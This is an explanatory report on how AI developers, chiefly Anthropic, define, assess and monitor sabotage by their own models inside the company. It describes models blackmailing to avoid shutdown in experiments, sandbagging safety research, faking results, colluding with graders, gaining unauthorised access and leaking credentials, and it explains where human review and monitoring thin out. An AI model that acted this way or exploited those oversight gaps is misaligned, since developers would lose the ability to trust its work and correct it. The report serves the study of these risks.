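# AI sabotage inside organisations: Anthropic's definition, the access that makes it possible, and how developers monitor for it

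## Why AI developers assess sabotage by their own models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now do much of the work at the companies that build them. They write software, generate training data for later models and help run experiments, including those that test whether a model is safe. A fault in a model's behaviour could therefore affect the next model, or the evidence about whether that model is safe, as well as the answers customers receive.

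Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published risk reports on sabotage since October 2025. It defines sabotage as a model autonomously using its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of later catastrophe. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose and why.

### An ordinary coding session

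Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices that a script for preparing training data has started to drop some records. She describes the fault in a coding tool and asks for a fix. The tool passes her request to a model, which can issue commands to open files, run programs and change code. The model opens the script, runs the tests and gets an error message. It finds the function that caused the error, edits four lines, reruns the tests and, once they pass, writes a short summary of the change. That might take thirty steps, and the engineer may have watched none of them. She reads the summary, looks over the four lines and accepts them.

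A model that works like this, carrying out a task over many steps by calling tools, is called an agent, and the record of its session is called a transcript. Here the transcript contains the engineer's request, any standing instructions from the company, every command with its result, and the final summary. It also includes the reasoning text, which the model writes to itself before each action or answer.

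Reasoning text is often the most informative part of a transcript because it can show why the model took a step as well as which step it took, but it is not a complete account. In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) said the model's reasoning text did not always faithfully reflect what drove its answers. The company added that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and that it had moved away from this practice in newer models.

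Nothing goes wrong in the engineer's session, but the model can change code that shapes a later model, and a person checks only part of the work. A sabotage report has to address both of these conditions.

### How models come to work inside the company that built them

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, and it often starts before the public can use the model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes this order as normal for the company's most advanced models. Employees used Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and building the safeguards for deployed models. Some of these uses had no human operator.

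The gap between internal and public use has since widened. Anthropic's staff had an early version of its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, when Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on that model, only a small set of outside customers had access. Anthropic has kept another model, which it calls Model 2, for internal use. Employees use it heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Safety checks that began only at release would have missed all of this use.

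Models are also doing longer jobs. In mid-2025 Anthropic found that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026 it rated Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Two months later, it wrote "hours or days" for Mythos Preview. These are the company's own summaries, not measurements on a single scale, but they show the same trend. Longer tasks leave more steps that nobody reads as they happen.

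The risk of sabotage depends on what models can do and how closely people check their work. Anthropic illustrates this with two extremes. If models could not reliably complete complex technical tasks, and people always reviewed and reworked what they produced, the company would consider serious sabotage very unlikely. If models routinely ran large technical jobs with very little oversight, as a senior engineer does, it would consider such sabotage "highly plausible", with the likelihood depending on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them.

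AI companies are the first place to look for sabotage because their models help develop later models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, focuses on models that are widely used at major AI companies. These models could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed, and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic expects the same concern to extend later to governments and other high-stakes settings.

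### Misalignment, and how it differs from misuse

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users would reject if they fully understood them. Misalignment does not require malice or anything like a human motive. Suppose the model in the coding session had been unable to fix the script and had quietly rewritten the tests so that they passed. The engineer wanted a clean test run, but she would have rejected this way of getting it.

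Researchers have produced more serious cases in staged settings. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran advanced models as agents in high-stakes simulations and found that some covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. In earlier experiments from the same line of research, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These results show that current training can leave such behaviour in a model, but they are a poor guide to how often it would appear in normal work, because the researchers built the scenarios.

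Where would it come from? In its update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorts the possible sources by whether they would leave traces in the later stages of training, when a developer shapes a model's behaviour. Two of them should:

- Direct misalignment: training rewards the bad behaviour itself. A model might learn to write code that returns whatever answer a test expects, without solving the problem, and then do the same in real work.
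- Emergent misalignment: training rewards a narrow and perhaps minor fault, which then spreads into different and possibly more dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

The other three are harder to find, because nothing in that later training data need look wrong:

- Pretraining misalignment: the model picks up a pattern from the mass of text in its initial training, and later training fails to suppress it. Anthropic believes this is the root cause of the blackmail behaviour.
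- Proxy misalignment: examples that are each harmless add up to a skewed lesson.
- Deceptive alignment: the model deliberately produces harmless-looking behaviour during training while its undetected reasoning serves other ends.

Misalignment can also be either pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in narrow circumstances that testing may not cover. A model that pursued a hidden aim everywhere might also undermine the tests meant to expose it. Testers would have to find the specific circumstances in which a context-dependent model misbehaved, though such a model would have no general reason to hide. Anthropic considered its case against context-dependent misalignment in Opus 4.6 weaker than its case against pervasive misalignment, because the former rests more heavily on which scenarios the company happened to test.

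If the engineer had asked the model to corrupt the training data and it had obeyed, that would have been misuse, because the harm would have begun with her. The Opus 4.6 report leaves out cases in which intentional harm by humans plays a central part, as Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) also pointed out. The article describes some tests in which Opus 4.6, while operating a computer, knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons development, which is misuse. In other tests, when instructed to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants, which is not misuse because nobody had asked it to deceive them.

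A developer can defend against misuse by screening requests and training the model to refuse dangerous ones. These measures do little against sabotage, where the request may be harmless, so the developer has to examine what the model did in response. Misuse and sabotage can overlap, since a person could deliberately create a misaligned model by tampering with training data. Anthropic has safeguards against this but concedes that it cannot definitively rule it out.

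### The policy behind the reports

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to stronger safeguards once a model gained specified dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in practice, the policy had by then mostly been applied to serious human misuse. The policy also required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" once a model passed a certain threshold in automating AI research. This document would have to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

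That threshold, called AI R&D-4 in the policy, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It triggered an argument about misalignment because more capable models are likely to get less oversight. Anthropic expects that models with roughly the abilities of its human research scientists would routinely carry out large technical jobs with very little human review, which it describes as the dangerous extreme.

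Opus 4 had not reached the threshold, so no rule required a report in 2025, but Anthropic wrote one as practice. Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete document of this kind from any leading AI developer, and they wanted to find the difficulties before a real decision depended on the answer. Anthropic also used the report to try out outside review. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety arguments both saw additional evidence and wrote their own assessments. Both endorsed the overall conclusion but raised doubts about parts of the argument. Anthropic called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it was describing the level of risk it found, not claiming to have met a target fixed in advance.

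Anthropic's next sabotage report, for Opus 4.6, was no longer a practice exercise, though it was still not strictly required. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that this model also fell short of the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. It had anticipated this difficulty when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, and had promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible policy because the threshold was hard to measure, and because a company that must report only after concluding that its own model is dangerous has a reason to delay that conclusion.

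Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, required regular Risk Reports covering the company's models together and made misaligned AI in high-stakes settings a separate category from research automation. It also weakened Anthropic's earlier commitment to bring its models' risks down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In the current policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument that models will not commit catastrophic sabotage. The company expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it. It does commit to reporting on its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the resulting risk. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

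### The reports in order

Five documents make up the series so far.

- **October 2025:** Anthropic released the pilot report on 28 October, concentrating on Claude Opus 4 and on evidence gathered up to 20 August.
- **February 2026:** The Claude Opus 4.6 report, the first under the promise made with Opus 4.5, appeared on 10 February by Anthropic's own log and reached the press on the 11th.
- **February 2026:** The first company-wide report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), set sabotage beside automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, and took in models that the company ran only internally.
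- **April 2026:** The Claude Mythos Preview update of 7 April assessed a model that was more capable than its predecessors and worked with more autonomy.
- **August 2026:** The second company-wide report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July and deals chiefly with Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

The February report covered this subject under "Sabotage", while the August report used the heading "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Outside reviews followed in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was the first, which METR published on 20 October.

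Anthropic also publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and test results, with each release. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, bears on the research-automation threshold, which by then was defined more strictly than the old AI R&D-4. It now requires either that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI capabilities are advancing, or can be expected to advance, at twice their former pace, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic gives the example that if a normal year multiplied effective scale by 9, a year at double pace would multiply it by 81, because growth compounds.

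In the card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met this threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that one day later, in an amendment to its share prospectus, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second a trend. On 5 November, METR had already found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's mid-July models met the threshold.

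Under the original policy, crossing a research threshold would have triggered the duty to write about misalignment. That duty now applies regardless, and crossing the threshold instead affects how far anyone can trust the evidence. Anthropic warns that AI systems at this level might do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment, and might be able to manipulate it. The policy therefore recommends that developers meet very high standards of evidence and examine whether their models have tampered with the material. Anthropic's plan in February was to issue a Risk Report every three to six months, so the first one since the November announcement should appear by mid-February 2027.

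## What counts as sabotage under Anthropic's definition

Anthropic's definition of sabotage is narrower than the everyday sense of wrecking things on purpose, because the damage has to make a later catastrophe more likely. In early 2026 the definition was also broader in one way, because it included damage that was not deliberate. Anthropic removed unintended damage from the definition within two months, so what the term covers depends on which report uses it.

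### The February 2026 wording, clause by clause

The fullest version of the definition is in the report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic repeated it unchanged in its first company-wide report later that month. It describes a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization". An affordance is something a model can do because of the tools, permissions, data or trust it has been given. Being able to edit training code is a powerful affordance, and so is being able to influence managers who trust the model's summary when deciding whether to release a product. A chatbot that only answers questions and has no tools has very few affordances. The definition doesn't specify when affordances become powerful.

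The words "within an organization" make sabotage an insider threat. A model that broke into a company from outside, or gave a member of the public dangerous advice, might do great harm without committing sabotage in this sense. Anthropic had AI developers and governments in mind, and two of the eight routes to harm in the Opus 4.6 report are outside Anthropic itself. Anthropic admitted that it knows less about how other organisations use its models.

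In this definition, "autonomously" means that the harm originates with the model, which can happen even while an engineer is using it. A model acts autonomously if an engineer asks it to fix a bug and it also weakens a security check without being asked. Weakening the check at the engineer's request would count as misuse.

The model must then "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" the organisation's "systems or decision-making". Systems include code, training data and security controls. A model could manipulate decision-making without changing any files, for example by leaving an awkward result out of a summary to mislead the people who decide whether its successor is safe. Anthropic's own example, altered safety research, falls under decision-making because the harm comes from what people later decide based on it.

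Finally, the tampering must raise "the risk of future catastrophic outcomes". The act may look trivial, and no catastrophe has to follow. But a model that emptied the payroll account would not meet the definition, however much money the company lost, unless the loss made a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, to mean harm on the largest scale, such as a threat to humanity's survival or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves the numerical thresholds in laws such as California's to separate documents.

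Anthropic's definition sets no minimum increase in risk, but the company gives priority to cases that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of catastrophe, for example a proportional rise of 50% or more. If the chance of a global catastrophe were 2%, a 50% rise would take it to 3%. Expected harm is probability multiplied by damage, so Anthropic reasons that such an act would add about half of the catastrophe's existing expected harm. This is why the company ranks sabotage close to the catastrophes themselves, although sabotage only makes them more likely.

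The Anthropic scaling policy in force since July 2026 sets a stricter test. Under it, developers should show that their systems will not commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody noticed. An altered safety result that a colleague corrected the next morning could fit the February definition, at least while people relied on it, but would not meet the policy's test.

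### How the wording changed

The idea predates the risk reports. In October 2024 Benton, Wagner and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*. They studied "sabotage capabilities", the abilities a model would need to subvert human oversight and decisions. A model with these abilities might covertly spoil tests of its own dangerous capabilities, undermine the monitoring of its behaviour, or influence decisions about its release. They tested whether a model could do such things and left open whether it would. Careless mistakes were hardly relevant, since a model can make them without being able to conceal anything.

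The 2025 pilot shifted the focus from the ability to commit sabotage to the risk of it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes this risk as that of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Bowman and colleagues wrote of "misaligned autonomous actions" in their summary, and the added word "misaligned" would exclude honest errors.

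In February 2026, Anthropic counted unintentional harm as sabotage. It wrote that a model might alter the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". It also said a model might do damage because it pursued dangerous goals persistently, pursued them only in some situations, or made "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". Outside readers seem to have paid little attention to the mistakes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model's "misaligned actions". That wording in effect restored the pilot report's restriction to misaligned actions.

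Anthropic did the same in its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, removing the words "inadvertently" and "sabotage" from the definition. It also renamed a pathway, from "targeted sabotage" of safety research to "targeted undermining". Anthropic limited the threat to actions that break Claude's constitution, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave, or that are "otherwise expected to be self-evidently undesirable". It wrote that the threat model "does not cover risks from 'honest mistakes' or intentional misuse", but gave no reason in that passage for excluding them.

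Under the April wording of the same passage, an action counts whether the model meant to increase the risk or the increase was only "a side-effect of a misaligned action". A model that disabled a log because the log slowed down its task would be covered, even if the log's purpose played no part in its decision. Anthropic made a matching change to one of the factors that determine how likely the harm is. In February this factor was how far models had "dangerous goals", and in April it became how prone they were to "the relevant concerning behaviors", whatever the cause.

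In April, Anthropic also changed "catastrophic outcomes" to "significantly harmful outcomes". The new phrase is looser, but the cases Anthropic puts first are as severe as before. Its example of a large enough effect was still a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe".

The August 2026 report kept April's core sentence and its exclusion, and named the threat "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI developers closely, says in his long commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the scenario explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes.

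Anthropic still uses the word "sabotage", however. The July version of its scaling policy, under the heading "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", discusses systems that could "carry out sabotage". It considers what AI systems could do if they were directed towards sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently". "Inadvertently" has a different role here. It describes how a system came to have a harmful aim, for instance through badly designed training, and the system can still pursue that aim with great care.

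### Misalignment as a property of a computation

Once the threat consists of misaligned actions, a good deal depends on what "misaligned" means, and the August report gives the word a formal definition. Anthropic calls misalignment "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model carries out in a particular context. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the definition has two conditions, and a computation is misaligned only if it meets both:

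- A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider the computation "unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or inconsistent with the model's constitution".
- The computation influences the model's output, or could plausibly do so.

This applies the label "misaligned" to a piece of a model's internal work rather than to the whole model. The same model could fix one bug in good faith and later, in a different context, arrive at a dishonest shortcut. Calling a model misaligned is then shorthand for saying that some of its computations are, and it is more useful to ask which ones and how often.

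Misalignment also does not have to be visible to count. Anthropic's example is scheming within a single forward pass, which is one run of the neural network and produces only a fragment of text. It counts because it shapes the output, even if the output looks harmless and the reasoning text shows nothing. The full understanding that the definition calls for might require tools for reading a network's internal workings that do not yet exist. The definition rightly separates bad behaviour from visible bad behaviour, but this means nobody can apply it directly. A transcript can reveal misaligned behaviour but cannot rule it out.

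Anthropic then sorts misalignment by several pairs of terms, which Mowshowitz paraphrases:

- Coherent or incoherent: coherent misalignment serves some goal or set of preferences that people would reject. Incoherent misalignment is bad behaviour with no such aim behind it.
- Pervasive or context-dependent: misalignment counts as context-dependent once its triggers are narrow enough for training and testing to miss it.
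- Known or unknown: misalignment is known if there is reason to think that it probably exists in that form and to that degree.
- Natural or engineered: engineered misalignment is somebody's deliberate work, whether a person's or an AI's, and includes the poisoning of training data. Everything else is naturally emerging.

Further labels describe consequences. Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways, and "harm-inducing" if it causes expected harm, "whether or not the harm is intended". Anthropic uses these terms to structure its argument in the August report, making one claim about known misalignment, separate claims about pervasive and context-dependent misalignment that it may not know about, and another about engineered misalignment.

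Mowshowitz likes the definition "a lot" but doubts some of its divisions. His best objection is to the distinction between context-dependent and pervasive misalignment. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain. Under the definition, that model is context-dependent, but it would behave well in tests for the same reason a pervasively misaligned model might, and it would be just as hard to find. The distinction works better when something arbitrary triggers the misbehaviour, such as an odd phrase in a prompt. Mowshowitz also finds the line between natural and engineered misalignment blurry, because a large part of the internet already consists of attempts to influence its readers, both people and AI models. He thinks ordinary propaganda should not count as engineering, but he has no clear rule for separating the two.

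### Five invented cases

The five invented cases below illustrate the definitions. All take place at an AI company that uses a model for research. The verdicts are this report's interpretation of Anthropic's wording, not rulings by Anthropic.

| Case | February 2026 wording | Wording since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model falsifies a result in a safety experiment | Sabotage | Covered |
| A model deletes files by accident | Sabotage if the loss raises the risk of catastrophe | Not covered |
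| A model follows a malicious employee's orders | Not sabotage | Not covered |
| A model leaks data because it judges its employer immoral | Sabotage if the leak raises the risk of catastrophe | Covered on the same condition |
| A model quietly underperforms on safety research | Sabotage if deliberate | Covered if deliberate |

A researcher asks a model to test whether its successor deceives users. Forty of the test runs crash, and the model fills in the missing scores with plausible numbers, which happen to make the successor look honest. This is close to Anthropic's example. The model might have wanted to protect its successor, or only to hand in a complete table. The wording since April covers both motives, because faking data is misaligned whatever the purpose. The February wording would also have covered the same false scores if the model had reported them by mistake, after mixing up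 two columns. The April wording would not, although the successor would look equally safe. A further condition is that somebody has to rely on the result, because invented scores in a trial run that the researcher had already thrown away raise no risk.

A model clearing disk space might delete a folder that it mistakes for temporary files, when the folder actually holds three months of monitoring records, including the only trace of an earlier problem. Under the February wording this could be sabotage, although "tamper" is an odd word for an accident. Deleting holiday photographs by mistake would not be, because losing them could not lead to a catastrophe. Since April, neither deletion has counted as sabotage.

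If a permission setting blocks the deletion and the model finds a way round it to finish the job, the model still means no harm to the records, but this is no longer an honest mistake by Anthropic's standards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) classes "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as an alignment issue in its discussion of several incidents where Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The same folder is deleted in both cases, but here the model overrode a limit it had reason to respect.

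If an employee who plans to sell access to the company's systems tells a model to build a backdoor into them, and it does, that is misuse, which Anthropic has always excluded from its definition. Under the August definition, the model's computation is still misaligned, because a reasonable person would surely find building the backdoor unethical, even though the threat model excludes the event. The employee could also work more slowly, by corrupting the training data so that a later model builds backdoors without being asked. That model would be acting on its own, and its misalignment would be engineered, which the August report does assess.

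A model sorting documents might conclude that its developer is hiding a hazard from the public and send the files to a newspaper. It would be acting autonomously, since nobody told it to send them, and abusing its access. No version of the definition makes an exception for good intentions. Whether the leak counts as sabotage depends on what was in the files. Leaking embarrassing emails would probably not make a catastrophe more likely, but leaking the model's own weights (the numbers needed to run a copy of it) or details of the company's security might well do so.

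Whether the leak was misaligned is a separate question. The August definition joins its criteria with "or", so a leak that breaks the law is misaligned even if most people would admire it. Mowshowitz proposes that the reasonable person must also find the computation unacceptable and unjustified on reflection, since good reasons can sometimes override a law or a rule, and in some situations every available course breaks one. Under that amendment, a justified leak would not be misaligned. His version is probably the better account of ethics, but it is a worse rule for a company that has to supervise thousands of sessions, because a model that wrongly believed it was justified would have the same belief as one that was right.

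Anthropic lists "diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant R&D" first among its pathways. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than one is able to, so a model can tamper with an organisation's work by holding back. For example, a model that could greatly improve a monitoring system might deliberately produce merely adequate work month after month, without touching anything it should not. The concern is with a pattern across a whole field of research, since a single lazy answer would not matter much.

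Defining misalignment as a property of a computation is useful here, because a model that holds back and a less capable model may produce identical work and differ only in what happened inside them. Mowshowitz describes an intermediate case, sandbagging that comes from a lack of motivation rather than a conscious plan. He thinks it clearly exists to some extent, but agrees that it is unlikely to be a serious problem yet. The definitions do not settle how to classify this case. If training has left a model indifferent to safety work, a reasonable person might call that objectionable or consider it a gap in the model's skills.

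### Whether honest mistakes should count

Critics and Anthropic disagree about the deleted folder. Mowshowitz argues that by excluding carelessness, Anthropic leaves out a likely source of the harm it is worried about. He points to recent failures at OpenAI in which, as he reads them, most of the damage was incidental, including damage to a training pipeline and, through it, to safety research. A company can lose the ability to trust its safety research even if no model set out to undermine it.

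He also passes on an argument made on Twitter by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. A model might be sloppy when it launches a group of helper agents or trains a new model, and the agents or the new model might then turn out misaligned. Under Anthropic's definition, the first model has done nothing misaligned, because it failed through lack of skill. This is a stronger point than a general complaint about bugs, because the definition excludes a mistake that can lead to the misalignment the report is about.

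Anthropic's definition doesn't count careless work as sabotage. If a careless model trains a misaligned successor, the developer still has to assess that successor before relying on it, and may find the misalignment then. The exclusion matters most when the careless work damaged the tests themselves. A bug in the code that scores a safety test could let a misaligned successor through, even though no misaligned behaviour led to the bug.

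Anthropic had included side effects of misaligned actions in April, and its August definition of "harm-inducing" covers harm that nobody intended. Mowshowitz therefore goes too far in describing the threat model as focused on intentional harm, to the neglect of a model that pursues its own ends and does damage along the way. The exclusion is narrower than he suggests, because it removes only cases in which the model lacked the skill or information to do better. Cases in which it knew enough and went ahead anyway still count. Anthropic also classes "motivated reasoning" as misaligned, so if a model convinced itself that a folder was safe to delete because that was convenient, the deletion would not count as an honest mistake.

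Anthropic's reasons for narrowing the definition have to be inferred from the arguments in its reports. The four main claims of the Opus 4.6 report were that training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that tests had found none, that the model could not have hidden them, and that it had limited ability to reason in secret and carry out complex long-term plans. None of these claims includes an estimate of how often the model makes consequential errors, so the February definition, which included mistakes, covered more than the argument did. Removing mistakes made the definition match the argument.

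There is also a practical reason to treat errors separately, which is that honest errors aren't concealed. A model concealing sabotage may behave well whenever it expects a check, so good results are weaker evidence than they seem. Code review, backups and repeated experiments catch a fair share of errors, whether people or models make them, and a developer can estimate how many slip through by counting the ones it finds later. Anthropic made a related point in February, when it wrote that ruling out coherent dangerous goals would make it "highly unlikely that the model is systematically resisting our attempts to study it". A definition that covered every consequential bug would combine concealed sabotage with ordinary quality control problems, even though evidence about one is of little use in assessing the other.

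That is a good reason to assess mistakes separately, but not to leave them unassessed. The other two threats in the August report are automated research and chemical and biological weapons, and neither clearly covers a model that ruins a safety test through incompetence. The exclusion also relies on the developer to judge whether its own model made an honest mistake, often with only a transcript as evidence. If it decides that the model did, the incident drops out of the misalignment estimate altogether. A separate estimate of the harm from mistakes would make that classification matter less, because a misclassified incident would still count towards the total.

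## The access that makes sabotage possible, and how it is limited

Whatever a model's motives, the harm it can do inside a company depends on the access it has there. It needs permission to delete something, for example, whether the deletion is careless or deliberate. By 2026 Anthropic had given its models a great deal of access. In April of that year, it wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions in its list of pathways, which are ways a model's actions could create the conditions for a later catastrophe. Anthropic could not rule out any of these pathways solely because the model lacked access.

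### What the models can touch

Most of the access that makes sabotage possible involves code. Claude models edit the programs that train new models, run Anthropic's servers and carry out its experiments. A change to training code could alter what a later model learns, and a change to infrastructure code could leave a security hole. Running code gives a model more immediate power than editing it, because a command takes effect at once, while an edit usually waits until somebody merges it into the shared codebase. According to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering article *How we contain Claude across products*, the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access had since become routine.

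Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove who they are. An agent on an engineer's computer may be able to read the engineer's credentials and use them to reach systems unrelated to its task, where its requests would appear authorised. In February 2026, as part of a security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. This tested misuse rather than sabotage, because the harmful intent was the researcher's, but a model stealing credentials on its own initiative would have had the same access. Anthropic does withhold one important permission, the ability to manage access controls. Mythos Preview did not have it in April, so it had no legitimate way to grant itself or another agent wider access.

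Models also write and edit data used to train later models. Tampering with this data could change how a later model behaves, and the damage is harder to undo than an ordinary bug because correcting the data doesn't fix a model already trained on it.

In research, a model may write an experiment, run it and explain the result. It could falsify the figures, compare a new safeguard with an unfairly weak alternative, or stop investigating once it found a convenient answer. Even if every file were intact afterwards, the tampering would mislead the researchers and affect any later work that relied on the result.

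Claude models also score answers during training, grade safety tests and check other models' sessions for signs of trouble. A grader that favoured certain answers would steer training towards them, and a monitor that overlooked certain actions would leave staff unaware of them. The grader and the model it grades may be closely related, or even the same model, so Anthropic also has to consider collusion, in which one hides the other's misconduct. Anthropic thought collusion unlikely for Mythos Preview. Company researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts and had seen no warning signs of deliberate score tampering.

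Developers train and run large models on clusters, which are big groups of linked machines with specialised chips. A model with access to a cluster can start jobs, delete other people's jobs or use up capacity they need. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs by mistake. More seriously, a model could start a copy of itself outside the usual safeguards. One protection Anthropic relies on is that the chips are so scarce and valuable that many employees might notice unexplained use, but it rates this protection as weak.

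Claude can also send messages to staff. It could offer an engineer an innocent explanation for suspicious code, or ask her to do something it has no permission to do itself. Messages can reach other models too. After the credentials exercise, the team shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, and somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

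A model needs no technical permission to advise decision-makers. The more a manager trusts its summaries of safety tests, the less likely she is to look at the tests herself, and an administrator cannot revoke that trust the way they could cancel a password.

Outsiders have no complete list of what Claude can reach inside Anthropic. After the security incidents of summer 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a follow-up letter listing questions Anthropic had not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic has a fair reason not to publish every detail, since a full list would also help an attacker. Without that list, though, outsiders have to judge Claude's access from general descriptions.

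### Autonomy, scale and thin human review

Wide access would matter much less if a competent person checked every action before it took effect. Anthropic's engineers divide an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, which they call the "blast radius". They believe better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely. But each new permission increases the possible damage.

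Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, originally asked for the user's approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. By February 2026, most users inside Anthropic had set it to approve code changes and simple commands, such as running tests, automatically. Other commands usually still needed a person's approval unless the user had allowed that type in advance. Anthropic considered this check weak because so few requests turned out to be malicious that people had little reason to stay alert.

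In May Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of the requests they saw. Most of those requests were probably fine, but the more requests people saw, the less attention they gave to each. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from checking each step to watching for problems. This is a sensible way to supervise one agent on a familiar task, but it is much harder with several agents at once or with commands the user doesn't fully understand.

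In February, Anthropic reported that its employees increasingly ran coding agents autonomously, some inside sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and some outside them. Employees occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments with no further supervision, though usually with restricted tools. By April, Anthropic was using either a sandbox or an automatic blocking system for the most autonomous kinds of internal use.

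The amount of work to review has grown too. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer spent the same time on review as before, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Engineers may spend longer on review, and models now do some of it, but human attention is unlikely to have grown eightfold.

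Scale also increases how often rare dangerous actions occur. If a model did something dangerous once in every million actions, one engineer might never see it, but a company whose agents took ten million actions a week would have about ten cases a week, each involving whatever access that agent had.

Anthropic's description of human involvement changed within two months. In February it wrote that its staff did not commonly leave any critical part of research and development to Claude alone, "without frequent human participation and review". In April it wrote that there was no critical part where it both expected Claude to be reliable and trusted it "without human review of work products". The April statement would allow a model to work alone for a day before anyone reviewed the result. This may reflect a change in practice, since staff were by then often giving Mythos Preview tasks that lasted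 hours or a day.

### Why Anthropic expects most of the risk in its own internal use

A model that only answers customers' questions has few of these affordances. Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the total catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from its own internal use of its models, partly because they are likely to receive many of their most powerful affordances there first. Models can also obtain large amounts of computing power most easily at Anthropic, and sabotage there could most affect the later course of AI development. Anthropic also says that goals such as self-preservation are most likely to become relevant in internal use. A model at Anthropic may be working on the system that will replace it, which is rarely the case for a model used for work such as accounting.

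In its August report, Anthropic called catastrophic harm from external use "unlikely compared with internal usage", but considered such harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic is much less able to observe and restrict what its models do outside the company. In February, it did not monitor outside customers' use for sabotage and relied on users and researchers to report strange behaviour.

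At another AI developer, Claude could in principle have the same kinds of access as at Anthropic, including access to training code, experiments and clusters. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using its tools to develop competing frontier models. The company thinks this probably prevents large, long-running deployments of that kind, but privacy protections limit how far it can enforce the rule. A developer that did use Claude this way would choose Claude's permissions and sandboxes itself.

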